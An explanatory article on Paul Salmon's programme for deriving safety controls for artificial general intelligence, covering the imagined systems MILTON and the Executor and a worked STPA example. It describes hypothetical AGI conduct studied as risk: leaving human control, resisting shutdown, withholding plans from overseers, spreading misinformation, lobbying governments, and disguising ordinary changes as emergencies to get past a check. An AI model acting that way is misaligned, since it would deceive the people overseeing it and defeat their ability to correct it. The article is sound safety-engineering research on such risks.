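# Paul Salmon on controls for artificial general intelligence, and the use of STPA to derive them

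## Salmon's research programme and the STPA method

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, including ones its designers never planned for. Paul Salmon, professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia, has argued since at least 2019 that AGI needs safety controls before it arrives, and that existing methods for analysing work and safety can help specify those controls. One candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what in a system, asks how each act of control could lead to harm, and turns the answers into requirements.

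Salmon's group does not appear to have published a full STPA of an AGI system. Its two journal studies of imagined AGIs used other methods to identify risks. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) examined MILTON, an imagined AGI that manages road transport in one Australian state. It used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork-Broken Links (EAST-BL), which identifies risks by removing flows of information between tasks or actors. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined the Executor, an imagined AGI-based uncrewed combat aircraft system. It combined EAST-BL with Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes (WDA-BN), which models a system's purposes and functions, then makes parts of that model fail.

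The MILTON study does use the theory behind STPA as an input. To build their models, McLean and colleagues drew on an existing diagram of who controls whom in Australian road transport. Analysts make this kind of diagram in the second step of STPA, but this one describes the present road system, with no AGI in charge. A short conference paper on the combat aircraft, *Summoning the demon?* (2023), reports three methods, while the journal study reports two, which leaves open the possibility that the group has tried STPA on an AGI.

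### AGI as a problem of safety management

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) designs work, tools and organisations around human abilities and wellbeing. Salmon has worked in the discipline for almost 25 years, created UniSC's Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science, and co-authored 23 books and more than 300 journal articles, according to UniSC's profile page, *Professor Paul Salmon*. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, Salmon traces the interest in AI safety to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job can leave the human operator with the hardest parts and less practice at them.

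Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) developed the argument about AGI itself in an article for general readers, *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. They expect harm to come more from an AGI's competence than from malice. An AGI given the task of preventing HIV might decide to kill everyone who carries the virus, and a military drone might wipe out a whole community to be certain of killing one target. Both could happen without any part of the machine failing. They add that many controls on human behaviour work through consciousness, emotion and moral values, none of which an AGI would need in order to do harm. People therefore have to design other controls, as safety specialists routinely do for hazardous systems.

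In the article, Salmon and colleagues take only a few sentences to propose how to do this. Analysts would model the existing controls in a particular system, then model the likely behaviour of an AGI "within this control structure" and look for safety risks. Where they found a gap, they would design a new control and run the model again to check whether the risk was gone. Readers who know STPA will recognise the outline and the phrase "control structure", but the article names neither STPA nor its parent theory and gives no worked example. The passage is best read as a plan that analysts could carry out with STPA or other methods.

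Two years later, *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021) reviewed how HFE methods could contribute to the design of an AGI, using Prometheus, the fictional AGI in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as its test case. The review identified fifteen categories of method and concluded that all of them could contribute, though some methods would need extension first. The abstract mentions neither STPA nor the theory behind it, so the paper's main finding gives no particular support to STPA over its rivals. The finding is also a judgement by specialists about their own methods, based on a fictional system, and because every category passed, it does little to help an analyst choose among them.

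The Australian Research Council funded the larger effort, a three-year project. According to UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, the project aimed to design and test three classes of controls (on developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider systems around it) and to give researchers and practitioners guidelines for using them. In his own account, Salmon describes risk studies of the two imagined systems, followed by recommendations for controls that were then still in preparation, and mentions no tests of controls.

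The project's timetable is out of date. UniSC cites a consensus that AGI will exist by 2050, and the 2019 article gave a range from 2029 to the end of the century. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Even so, anyone who wants the controls ready before AGI arrives has much less time than the project assumed.

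Salmon has kept a broad view of where controls belong. Salmon's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (2025) called for controls on all the interactions between the people, organisations and technology in a sociotechnical system, not only on the AI. This is the main reason STPA suits the programme, since the method puts regulators, managers, operators and software into one diagram and analysts ask the same questions about each.

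### Accidents without a broken part

STPA is based on the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and STPA is a procedure for finding possible accidents in advance. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast both with an older practice in which engineers split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the figures. In a related practice, engineers trace an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments injure someone. Engineers can prevent the accident by breaking the chain at any link.

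Both practices work well for pumps and valves. They require that components behave the same in isolation as they do together, and that failures follow some probability distribution. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not meet the second condition. In a system with a lot of software, components that all meet their specifications can still cause a loss together.

Leveson and Thomas's most everyday example comes from the coast of Washington state, where car ferries connect the islands. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Drivers parked on the ferry and turned off their engines, and the cars then moved with the ferry. On arrival none of the rental cars would start, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had removed them. Leveson and Thomas point out that no component of the car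 had failed, because the device acted exactly as its designers intended.

STAMP accounts for this by treating safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something, called the controller, has to keep the system's behaviour within limits, and accidents happen when those limits are missing, wrong or unenforced. A broken component is one of several ways this can happen. Control is meant broadly, and includes machine interlocks, maintenance procedures, laws, insurance premiums and the incentives a company gives its staff.

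### The four steps

The ferry incident is small enough to show all four steps of Leveson and Thomas's method, though they do not apply the method to it themselves. Their worked example is an aircraft's braking system.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing. The rental company does not want thieves to take its cars, and the renters and the ferry operator do not want transport to stop. Then come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, under the worst conditions around it, will lead to a loss. Two will do for the ferry:

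- H-1: a person without authority can drive the car (leads to theft).
- H-2: the car cannot move when its rightful driver needs to move it (leads to loss of transport).

A faulty motion sensor would not belong on this list, because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes so early tends to make the analyst overlook others. Hazards must also be conditions that the designers can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, so their hazard is the release of the material. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards, and never using the word "unsafe" in one, because the hazard should state what unsafe means. Reversing each hazard gives a first constraint on the whole system, for example that the car must be able to move when its rightful driver needs to move it.

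Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and what they control, with higher authority placed higher on the page. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. In the ferry case, the rental company sets the rule that the device follows, the device can disable the car, the driver can start it, and the ferry's crew tell drivers when to board and leave. The device receives feedback on whether the engine is running and whether the car is moving. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone will send the command or that whoever receives it will obey.

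The drawing can reveal problems before any further analysis. Here, the driver and the device can give the same car opposite commands, and the design doesn't specify which takes priority. The drawing also has no line from the ferry's crew to the device or the rental company, although the crew are the ones who know the cars are at sea.

**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The definition specifies a context because designers would not include a command that was dangerous in every situation. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe, and say the list is provably complete. The table applies them to the command "disable the car", treated as a state that the device can keep on or release.

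| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The device leaves the car drivable when a thief tows it away (H-1) | The device must disable the car when a thief tows it away |
| Given when unsafe | The device disables a rightfully parked car on a moving ferry (H-2) | The device must not disable a rightfully parked car on a moving ferry |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The device disables the car only after the thief has driven off in it (H-1) | The device must disable the car within a set time after the towing starts |
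| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The device keeps the car disabled after the renter returns with the key (H-2) | The device must release the car when the renter returns with the key |

The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration, so the analyst leaves it blank for a single button press. Each requirement in the right-hand column restates the unsafe action as a condition that the controller must meet, which the handbook calls a "controller constraint". STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts include unsafe actions even where safeguards already exist. The second row, for example, belongs in the table even though tow trucks wait at the dock.

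A device that senses only motion and whether the engine is on cannot meet both of the first two requirements, because a car on a tow truck and a car on a ferry both move with the engine off.

**Loss scenarios.** In the last step, the analyst identifies why an unsafe control action could occur. The controller may have physically failed, its decision rule may be flawed, or another controller may have sent it a bad instruction. Its process model, which is what it takes to be true of the thing it controls, may also be wrong. In the ferry example, the process model is wrong. The sensor correctly reports motion, the device registers a theft, and nothing in the design provides feedback to correct the error. The analyst also looks for cases in which the controller acts properly but the system does not respond, as when the device sends its command but a stuck relay leaves the stolen car drivable.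 If security is in scope, the analyst also considers how an adversary could produce the same effects, for instance by blocking the sensor's signal.

Scenarios like these yield more precise requirements. The device must either be able to tell a ferry from a tow truck or let the renter's key override it. STPA does not determine which option to use. Leveson and Thomas warn against settling on a solution early because a better one may go unnoticed.

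### Evidence for the method, and its reach into AI

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison they know of, it found all the causes that older techniques found and more, at much lower cost. Their claim calls for some caution, because they are assessing their own method and refer readers to workshops at MIT for details. It also concerns engineered systems such as aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what industrial disasters can teach the developers of AI, lists whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems among its open questions. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may take its completion as proof that the system is safe.

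*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), by other researchers, applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable current models, and identifies eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This meets the handbook's rules for defining a hazard because it describes a condition of the whole system, not a fault in a single part.

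An AGI of the kind Salmon's group imagines poses a further difficulty because the analyst has no finished design to examine. STPA is better suited to this than most methods. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it at the concept stage, when an incomplete control structure is enough, and say the later steps need at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Because nobody has built such a system, the analyst has to take even those three from a written description.

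## Describing a future AGI system and finding its risks

The argument for inventing an AGI to analyse is based on a gap that Salmon's group found in published research. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviews sixteen peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject, found by searching three academic databases in August 2020 and following up the reference lists. Eight were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Two examined whether existing law and risk management standards are adequate for AGI, and one surveyed people's opinions of it.

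Only three of the sixteen specified what their AGI would do. The rest discussed a generic AGI. McLean and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because most formal risk assessment methods need a description of tasks and goals, and the newer ones also need a description of the surrounding system. An analyst studying a generic AGI can note that it might escape human control, but cannot work out which missing message or whose decision would allow it.

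The risks in the articles fell into six broad categories: an AGI leaving human control, unsafe goals, unsafe development (for example in a race to be first), poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and threats to humanity as a whole. None of the articles concerned weapons or healthcare. The lack of military research is notable because a 2017 survey by Seth Baum had counted 45 active AGI projects, nine with military connections.

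Part of the gap comes from the search. The review excluded books, preprints and conference papers, and computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences, as McLean and colleagues concede. The count of sixteen therefore understates how much people had written about AGI risk even in 2020, and the review covers nothing since. The group acted on the finding that few systems had been described.

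### Building MILTON

Human factors researchers use the term "envisioned world problem" for the difficulty of studying work in a setting that does not exist yet. One way to address it is to describe the future setting in enough detail that ordinary methods of analysis can be applied to it. The group did this for MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), its imagined AGI system for managing road transport.

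McLean and colleagues set MILTON in about 2050, under government ownership and control. Fully autonomous cars share the roads with partly automated and conventional ones. MILTON directs the autonomous vehicles, the road infrastructure, the electronic signs and the surveillance systems, while a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON. It starts with four stated goals:

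- **Safety:** fewer crashes, deaths and injuries among all road users.
- **Efficiency:** less congestion, shorter journeys and better movement of freight.
- **Environment:** lower emissions and less air pollution.
- **Economy:** a cheaper transport system that supports economic growth.

The team described the future AGI system in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current road transport functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they built an abstraction hierarchy, a layered diagram that links a system's purposes to the functions that serve them and to the physical things that carry out those functions. They drew on their experience of road safety and on the STAMP model of today's road system. They also considered legal, privacy and public trust requirements for the AGI.

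Six of the eight authors then met for two days and turned the description into three networks. The task network divides five high-level tasks into 37 sub-tasks. The high-level tasks are operating the road system, monitoring it, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and public relations. Humans monitor only the management of the AGI. The social network has 33 actors, including MILTON, the police, cyclists, insurers, smartphone apps and the state government. The information network has 41 pieces of information that tasks and actors need from one another. These include traffic status, crash data, the AGI's plans and its "imagination", by which the team means its simulations of different courses of action.

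### Breaking the links

In EAST-BL, analysts first list the information that has to pass along each link in the task and social networks. For example, traffic status must go from the monitoring task to the operating task, and from MILTON to the drivers of partly automated cars, who need it to choose a route. The analysts then suppose that the information does not arrive and write down what could go wrong. One author did this for MILTON, Salmon checked the results, and the rest of the team reviewed them and settled disagreements by discussion.

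The procedure produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. McLean and colleagues sorted them into categories. A single risk could go into several categories, so the category counts below add up to more than these totals.

| Category | Between tasks | Between actors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 |
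| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| Design | none reported | 26 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 |
| **All risks** | **141** | **222** |

Most of the published examples are mundane. If MILTON does not pass crash and injury data to vehicle manufacturers, they cannot use it to design safer cars. If the public cannot see what the road system costs, road users may stop trusting MILTON. The risks of losing control also arise when information is not passed on. If the task of managing the AGI does not pass MILTON's objectives to the task of operating it, MILTON may choose functions of its own and leave its operators' control. If MILTON does not send its plans to its controllers, they cannot keep an appropriate level of control over it.

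The total of 363 risks depends on how finely the team divided the information. In the published examples, each risk is one piece of information missing from one link. The task network has only 15 links, so each link produced about nine risks. A team that split "crash/injury data" into two items would have found more risks in the same system.

McLean and colleagues describe the harm to MILTON's learning and self-improvement as a core finding, but their method made it almost inevitable, because a machine that learns from data will learn less from less data. They coded risks as impeding improvement of MILTON, of the road system, or of both. These three categories cover all 141 risks in the task network and 221 of the 222 in the social network, so the finding gives developers little help in deciding which data to protect first.

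The finding on public relations is more useful. Seventy-three risks could damage MILTON's standing with the public, and managing public relations connects to every other task in the network. A distrustful public might demand MILTON's removal. McLean and colleagues say that earlier research on AGI risk had not identified this problem. A discussion of AGI in general would miss it because it doesn't consider an AGI with a particular job, a government owner and several million people who depend on it.

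### The missing links

The study has an unexplained discrepancy in which links its social network includes. McLean and colleagues say it includes only links between MILTON and the 32 other actors, in both directions. That would allow at most 64 links, but they report 546. The scores they publish for each actor fit the larger number. For instance, the police send information to about 26 other actors and receive it from about 28, which would be impossible if MILTON were their only contact. MILTON's own scores correspond to 19 outgoing links and 12 incoming ones.

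The team most likely drew the whole network, used it to calculate the statistics, and then broke only MILTON's links. In every published example of a risk between actors, MILTON is the sender or the receiver, and McLean and colleagues list the omission of interactions between other actors as a limitation of the study. If this is right, the 222 risks come from about 31 links, and the team left more than 500 unbroken. The results would then omit, for example, the risk that a state government fails to pass crash trends to the federal road regulator. That would be a large omission for a programme intended to develop controls across the whole sociotechnical system.

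EAST-BL has another limit that affects the risks of lost control. As the team applied it, it covers information that fails to arrive, but not false information that does. If MILTON sent its controllers a misleading plan, the link would be intact and the procedure would not flag a problem. The procedure also doesn't distinguish between a broken cable and MILTON deliberately withholding information. The paper acknowledges that MILTON might withhold information "intentionally or unintentionally", but the two would require very different controls.

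In the paper's most dramatic warnings, MILTON has the information it needs but uses it in ways people would not want, so the risk does not come from broken links. MILTON would probably have no direct connection with cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, and would have to reach them through apps, the media and social media. McLean and colleagues suggest that it could use those channels for misinformation, such as a campaign to remove human drivers from the roads. It could also lobby governments, or influence insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. They think MILTON would probably eventually recommend eliminating the road transport system because of the deaths, costs and environmental damage. McLean and colleagues used the network to help identify which channels MILTON could exploit, but the idea that it would exploit them came from their own reasoning and the existing literature on AGI.

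### The Executor

With its imagined combat aircraft, the group could use a method that deals with goals more directly. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) analysed this aircraft with WDA-BN alone. The fuller 2024 study added EAST-BL.

Work domain analysis produces the same kind of layered diagram that the team used to design MILTON. The system's purposes are at the top, followed by its values and priorities, its functions, and its physical resources. Treadwell and Naikar's *The Application of Work Domain Analysis to Defining Australia's Air Combat Capability* described the country's combat aircraft in this way while new types were joining the fleet, to help the air force decide how best to use its current and future jets. Unlike Treadwell and Naikar, Salmon's group had no existing organisation to describe, so it had to invent the system before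 drawing the diagram.

In WDA-BN, the analyst supposes that one item in the diagram (a "node") fails, and follows the connections to see what else is affected. In an invented example, a combat aircraft has the purpose of destroying a target, the value of sparing civilians, the function of identifying people near the target, and a camera. If the camera fails, the aircraft may miss people near the target, which is a familiar engineering problem. If the value fails while everything else works, the aircraft detects the civilians and attacks anyway. EAST-BL could easily overlook this danger because it looks for broken information links, and no message has gone missing.

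In their 2022 study, Salmon and colleagues found that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or that becomes so intelligent that humans can no longer manage it. Poor performance was a lesser concern. These rankings must be the analysts' own judgement, since there are no accident records for such an aircraft. *Summoning the demon?* reports the same conclusion, but Read, Salmon and largely the same co-authors wrote it, so it adds little independent support.

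The 2024 study sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. The first three correspond to an aircraft that does its job badly, one that pursues its goals at the expense of other things people value, and one that has become more capable than its human managers. In writing on AI risk, enfeeblement usually means that people lose skills and authority as they leave more to machines. Judging by its name, over-control could mean either that people restrict the AGI until it cannot work properly or that the AGI restricts people.

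Salmon and colleagues judge that defence organisations' existing processes for designing and managing equipment through its life can handle most of the sub-optimal performance risks. All the other risks need new controls. Conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. By implication, it has dealt with over-control and enfeeblement in some form, which is plausible at least for enfeeblement, given Bainbridge's point about operators who lose practice. That experience is evidently not enough for an AGI, because Salmon and colleagues list both among the risks that still need work.

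Real combat aircraft are becoming more like the Executor. The Royal Australian Air Force (2025) described the collaborative combat aircraft now in development as semi-autonomous machines that work with humans rather than replace them. In July 2026 BAE Systems unveiled Brontanax, which OECD's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* (2026) describes as the UK's first autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft, intended for electronic warfare and precision strikes. Engineers could compare the sub-optimal performance risks on the Executor list with what goes wrong in aircraft like these. They would learn much less about super-intelligence this way, because neither source describes an aircraft with general intelligence.

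### How far to trust the lists

Neither the MILTON study nor the Executor study gives probabilities for its risks, and the number of risks in a category does not measure how dangerous that category is. Of MILTON's 363 risks, 132 concern efficiency and only three concern self-preservation, but a single case in which MILTON resists being switched off could matter more than every inefficient journey on the list. Deciding how to spend a limited safety budget would require estimates of likelihood and severity from elsewhere, and for an AGI those estimates would be largely guesswork.

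The lists also depend on what the researchers already believed. To build MILTON's networks, the team drew on its own 2021 review, in which the first category of risk is an AGI that leaves human control. Finding 21 risks of that kind in MILTON therefore does not independently confirm the older worry. It does make the worry more specific than older philosophical discussions usually did, because each risk now has a sender, a receiver and a missing piece of information that a critic can dispute.

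Different assumptions would have led the analysis to different risks. If MILTON belonged to a private operator paid per journey instead of a government, the operator would have reasons to keep the roads busy, and the analysis might identify conflicts between revenue and safety. McLean and colleagues also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, which is odd because it reaches the public through apps and social media. They fairly describe their results as "only a sub-set of potential risks".

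Nobody outside the research team validated the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues explain that no experts are available, since they know of no AGI road management system under development. This is only partly convincing, because traffic engineers, police and AI researchers could each have checked the parts of the model they know about. A separate team could also have repeated the analysis from the same description. Comparing the two lists of risks would have shown how much the results depended on the method and how much on the people using it.

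A more immediate difficulty for someone who wants to specify controls is that the published tables of MILTON's risks list the sender, the receiver, the missing information and the outcome, but not who should make sure that the information arrives or who could act if it did not.

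## From the control structure to requirements for developers, regulators and users

Unlike those tables, a control structure records who directs whom and what feedback each gets in return. Salmon's group does not appear to have published one for an AGI, but it has published one for Australia's current road system, which the MILTON team used as a starting point.

### Who controls Australian roads

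In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2023) asked whether Australia's existing arrangements could cope with new road technologies, such as highly automated cars and cameras that use AI to spot drivers holding phones. Over three workshops, they extended an earlier STAMP model of road safety in Queensland to the whole country. Ten outside experts from government, research, consulting and technology firms then reviewed the model level by level and identified missing actors, controls and feedback.

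The diagram has one side for designing and building the road system and another for operating it. Thirteen international actors, including foreign vehicle makers, influence both sides from above.

| Level | Actors in design and construction | Actors in operations | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parliaments and legislatures | 10 | 11 | Laws on vehicle standards |
| 2. Government agencies, courts, industry and user groups, universities | 28 | 33 | The national road safety strategy |
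| 3. Operational delivery and management | 19 | 25 | Driver licensing and vehicle recalls |
| 4. Project teams (design) or local managers (operations) | 11 | 17 | Control of traffic signals |

At Level 5 are the work of design and testing on one side, and the vehicles, road users and roads on the other.

A control structure can include many actors but little control. In the Queensland model, Salmon, Read and Stevens (2016) found fewer formal control structures than in other safety-critical industries, and many relationships in which one party influences another without controlling it. An arrow on such a diagram may therefore represent only a form of influence, such as an advertising campaign.

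Read and colleagues looked for gaps by reviewing the experts' comments, comparing the model with published models of aviation, rail, construction and a military missile exercise, and drawing on their own knowledge. Several of the gaps would matter a great deal for controlling an AGI. Australia had no independent road safety regulator. Its transport accident investigator could independently examine accidents involving aircraft, trains and ships, but not cars. If a manufacturer found that its car's vision system was unreliable in certain weather, no process required it to tell governments, dealers or buyers.

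There was also no feedback on how road users change their behaviour as automated vehicles arrive, because no agency could systematically track it. For example, cyclists might learn that automated cars always stop, begin pulling out in front of them, and then misjudge a car with a human driver.

Comparison with other industries is a good way to find controls that road transport should already have. It is less likely to find controls that no industry has needed before, which some AGI risks may require. For example, an AGI might deliberately mislead its supervisors, and airlines and railways have never had to supervise a machine that might do that.

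In this diagram, MILTON would do much of its work near the bottom of the hierarchy, at Level 4 of operations, where traffic management centres now control the signals. It would also collect much of the data on crashes, infringements and traffic flows that the agencies near the top, at Level 2, depend on.

Read and colleagues suggest STPA as a possible next step for specific technologies, though they are less enthusiastic about it than Leveson and Thomas. They say that evidence of its reliability and validity is limited, that its output can become unwieldy, and that it does not explicitly identify risks that arise when several failures interact. They also cite a criticism that STAMP's hierarchy encourages micromanagement and makes safety managers wait for feedback before they act.

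### Three places to put a control

The group sorts AGI controls by where they belong: on developers, inside the AGI, or in the wider system. UniSC gives examples for the last two classes, but says only that controls on developers are meant to ensure that developers create safe systems. The MILTON study adds some proposals in its discussion. McLean and colleagues do not sort these proposals by class, but the proposals fit roughly as follows.

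| Class | UniSC's examples | Proposals in the MILTON study |
|---|---|---|
| On developers | None | Use complete, diverse and high-quality training data |
| Inside the AGI | Common sense, morals, operating procedures, decision rules | Common-sense knowledge for judging whether data are accurate; tolerance of missing or unexpected data; rules for trading off conflicting goals; a display of the AGI's data, simulations and plans |
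| In the wider system | Regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance, infrastructure | Human oversight of the AGI's reasoning; new systems for monitoring the roads |

The rules for conflicting goals could set a minimum and a maximum priority for each task. McLean and colleagues suggest that without such rules, MILTON might cope with its 37 sub-tasks by dropping some. A minimum priority for safety would prevent MILTON from abandoning safety to keep traffic moving.

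The Executor study calls for the same three classes of control. In their earlier paper on that aircraft, Salmon and colleagues wrote that work on designing controls for AGI was urgently needed. McLean and colleagues also leave developing controls for MILTON's risks to further research. Most published proposals are therefore still aims. For example, a developer told to use "high-quality" data would not know what to measure or when the data were good enough.

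The classes also do not specify who is responsible for each control. A display of MILTON's plans belongs inside the AGI, but the developer has to build it, the management team has to read it, and a regulator may have to require it. STPA requires the analyst to assign these responsibilities.

### Four controllers and sixteen ways to go wrong

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the group's publications. It applies STPA to MILTON with three hazards:

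- H-1: vehicles come closer to people or to one another than a set minimum distance.
- H-2: MILTON directs traffic outside the limits that its human controllers have set.
- H-3: people or emergency vehicles cannot reach the places they need to reach.

Four controllers each have one control action.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Roll out an update to MILTON and the cars it directs | Test results and error logs |
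| Regulator | Suspend MILTON's control of a district | Incident reports and audits |
| AGI management team | Hold one of MILTON's plans so that it cannot take effect | MILTON's plans and its reasons for them |
| Driver of a partly automated car | Take over the driving | The view of the road and the car's warnings |

The analyst then considers each action under the four kinds of unsafe control action.

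| Controller | Not given | Given when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leaves a known braking fault uncorrected (H-1) | Rolls out an update that some cars cannot interpret (H-1) | Rolls out an update before the management team knows what it changes (H-2) | Stops halfway, so that neighbouring cars merge by different rules (H-1) |
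| Regulator | Leaves MILTON in control after repeated breaches of its limits (H-2) | Suspends MILTON when nobody is ready to run the signals (H-1, H-3) | Suspends MILTON months after the breaches began (H-2) | Lifts the suspension before the developer has corrected the fault (H-2) |
| Management team | Lets through a plan that cuts off a hospital (H-3) | Holds a plan that keeps traffic away from a crash scene (H-1) | Holds a plan after half the signals have changed (H-1) | Keeps holding a plan to reopen a road after the crash scene is clear (H-3) |
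| Driver | Does not take over when the car has missed a cyclist (H-1) | Takes over among automated cars that are too closely spaced for human reactions (H-1) | Takes over too late to brake (H-1) | Lets go before the automation has resumed control (H-1) |

All sixteen candidates here lead to a hazard, partly because each chosen action lasts for some time. A full analysis would also cover the controllers' other actions, each in several contexts, and could easily run to hundreds of rows. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, calls STPA "a very complex technique".

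### From an outdated screen to a requirement

Suppose the management team lets through the plan that cuts off a hospital. At 7:00 MILTON submits a plan to divert lorries around a closed bridge. The team reads it, finds nothing wrong and lets it go ahead. At 7:20 traffic builds up and MILTON changes the diversion, which now blocks the road that ambulances use. The team would have held the new version, but their screen still shows the old one.

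The team's process model is out of date, which can happen even when nothing has broken. The developer may have designed the screen to refresh only when MILTON submits a new plan, while MILTON treats the change as an adjustment to the old one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* cites finding such design flaws as one of STPA's strengths. Alternatively, the network may have failed, the revision may be waiting behind two hundred others, or MILTON may have withheld it because the team held a similar plan last week. The analyst lists all these causes because a better network would fix only one of them.

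"The management team must be aware of MILTON's plans" would be a poor requirement because nobody could test it. A better version would be:

- **Requirement:** no command from a revised plan may reach a vehicle or signal until the revision has been on the management team's screen for five minutes.
- **Owner:** the developer's head of safety engineering.
- **Test:** before each release, the regulator revises 500 plans in a simulator and keeps some of the revisions off the team's screen. The release fails if any command gets through early.

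The numbers are placeholders, and replacing them would require trials with real operators to measure how long people need to read a plan. The requirement stops the commands whether the network has failed or MILTON has withheld the revision, as long as MILTON cannot alter the blocking mechanism.

The requirement also creates a problem already listed in the table. If MILTON revises a plan to keep traffic away from a new crash, a five-minute wait could endanger people at the scene. The analyst might exempt a short list of emergency measures that the team has approved in advance, such as turning nearby signals red. The analyst would then check whether MILTON could pass off an ordinary change as an emergency.

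People can also read a plan without understanding it. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might combine tasks in ways that make no sense to the people who work with it. The developer could test team members' understanding in regular exercises by asking them to predict how a plan will change ambulance routes. If they are often wrong, showing them a plan on a screen for five minutes provides little control.

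The other three controllers need requirements as well. The developer must ensure that all the cars in a district change to new merging rules together, or that none do. Before suspending MILTON, the regulator must confirm that the traffic management centre has enough staff to run the signals. A yearly drill in one district could test whether it does.

However, the regulator in the example may not exist. Read and colleagues reported that Australia planned a new regulator for automated vehicles already in service. They expected it to work mainly on operations, and reported that the government had not yet announced how independent it would be. Parliament might therefore first have to create a regulator with the power to suspend an AGI.

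Human factors research gives reasons to doubt that drivers could meet the obvious requirement for them, which is to take over in time to brake. Read and colleagues cite a field study in which drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, reacted more slowly to hazards and did more things besides driving. A better requirement would make the manufacturer responsible for warning the driver a set number of seconds in advance. Read and colleagues also found that existing licences take no account of automated vehicles, so the licensing authority could then require drivers to practise taking over.

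### What STPA adds to EAST-BL

An analyst using EAST-BL would find part of this problem, because the published MILTON risks include plans that never reach the AGI's controllers. The MILTON study also lists "commands" among its pieces of information, so breaking the links that carry them could reveal many of the entries under "not given".

The other three kinds of unsafe control action are harder to find by breaking links. If the regulator suspends MILTON when nobody is ready to run the signals, the danger comes from MILTON receiving the order and carrying it out. EAST-BL might reveal one cause, that nobody told the regulator about the staff shortage, but it has no step for checking whether a command that did arrive was wrong, late or in force for too long.

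EAST-BL has broader coverage than STPA. MILTON's social network includes insurers, the media and smartphone apps, which can influence drivers but have no formal authority over them. An analyst who draws a hierarchy of commands could easily leave them out. Read and colleagues recommend EAST-BL as a complement to STPA and suggest adding a network of controls to the wider EAST method. An analyst could use EAST to find out who exchanges information with whom, then apply STPA wherever one party can direct another. The group has not published a comparison of the two methods on the same AGI, so the case for combining them is based on what analysts look for with each.

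### Where the analysis can go wrong

The worked example leaves out some important controllers. A transport minister worried about congestion before an election might tell the management team to hold fewer plans. The five-minute rule would still be in force and the developer would still pass the regulator's test, but the team would no longer use the time to stop anything. Read and colleagues' model would help an analyst notice this, because it includes the political objectives that ministers pass down to agencies. It also places foreign manufacturers outside the Australian hierarchy. If a foreign company developed MILTON, an Australian regulator might have little power over its design decisions.

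The example also omits MILTON itself as a controller, although MILTON directs cars, signals and signs. An analyst could easily add it with the actions its designers intended, such as assigning a route. But in the MILTON study, the hypothetical system also lobbies governments and spreads misinformation, which nobody designed it to do. Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of unsafe control action are complete, but this applies only to the actions an analyst has listed, and an AGI may find others. This is a more serious problem for STPA than the number of rows, because more work on the same diagram would not solve it.

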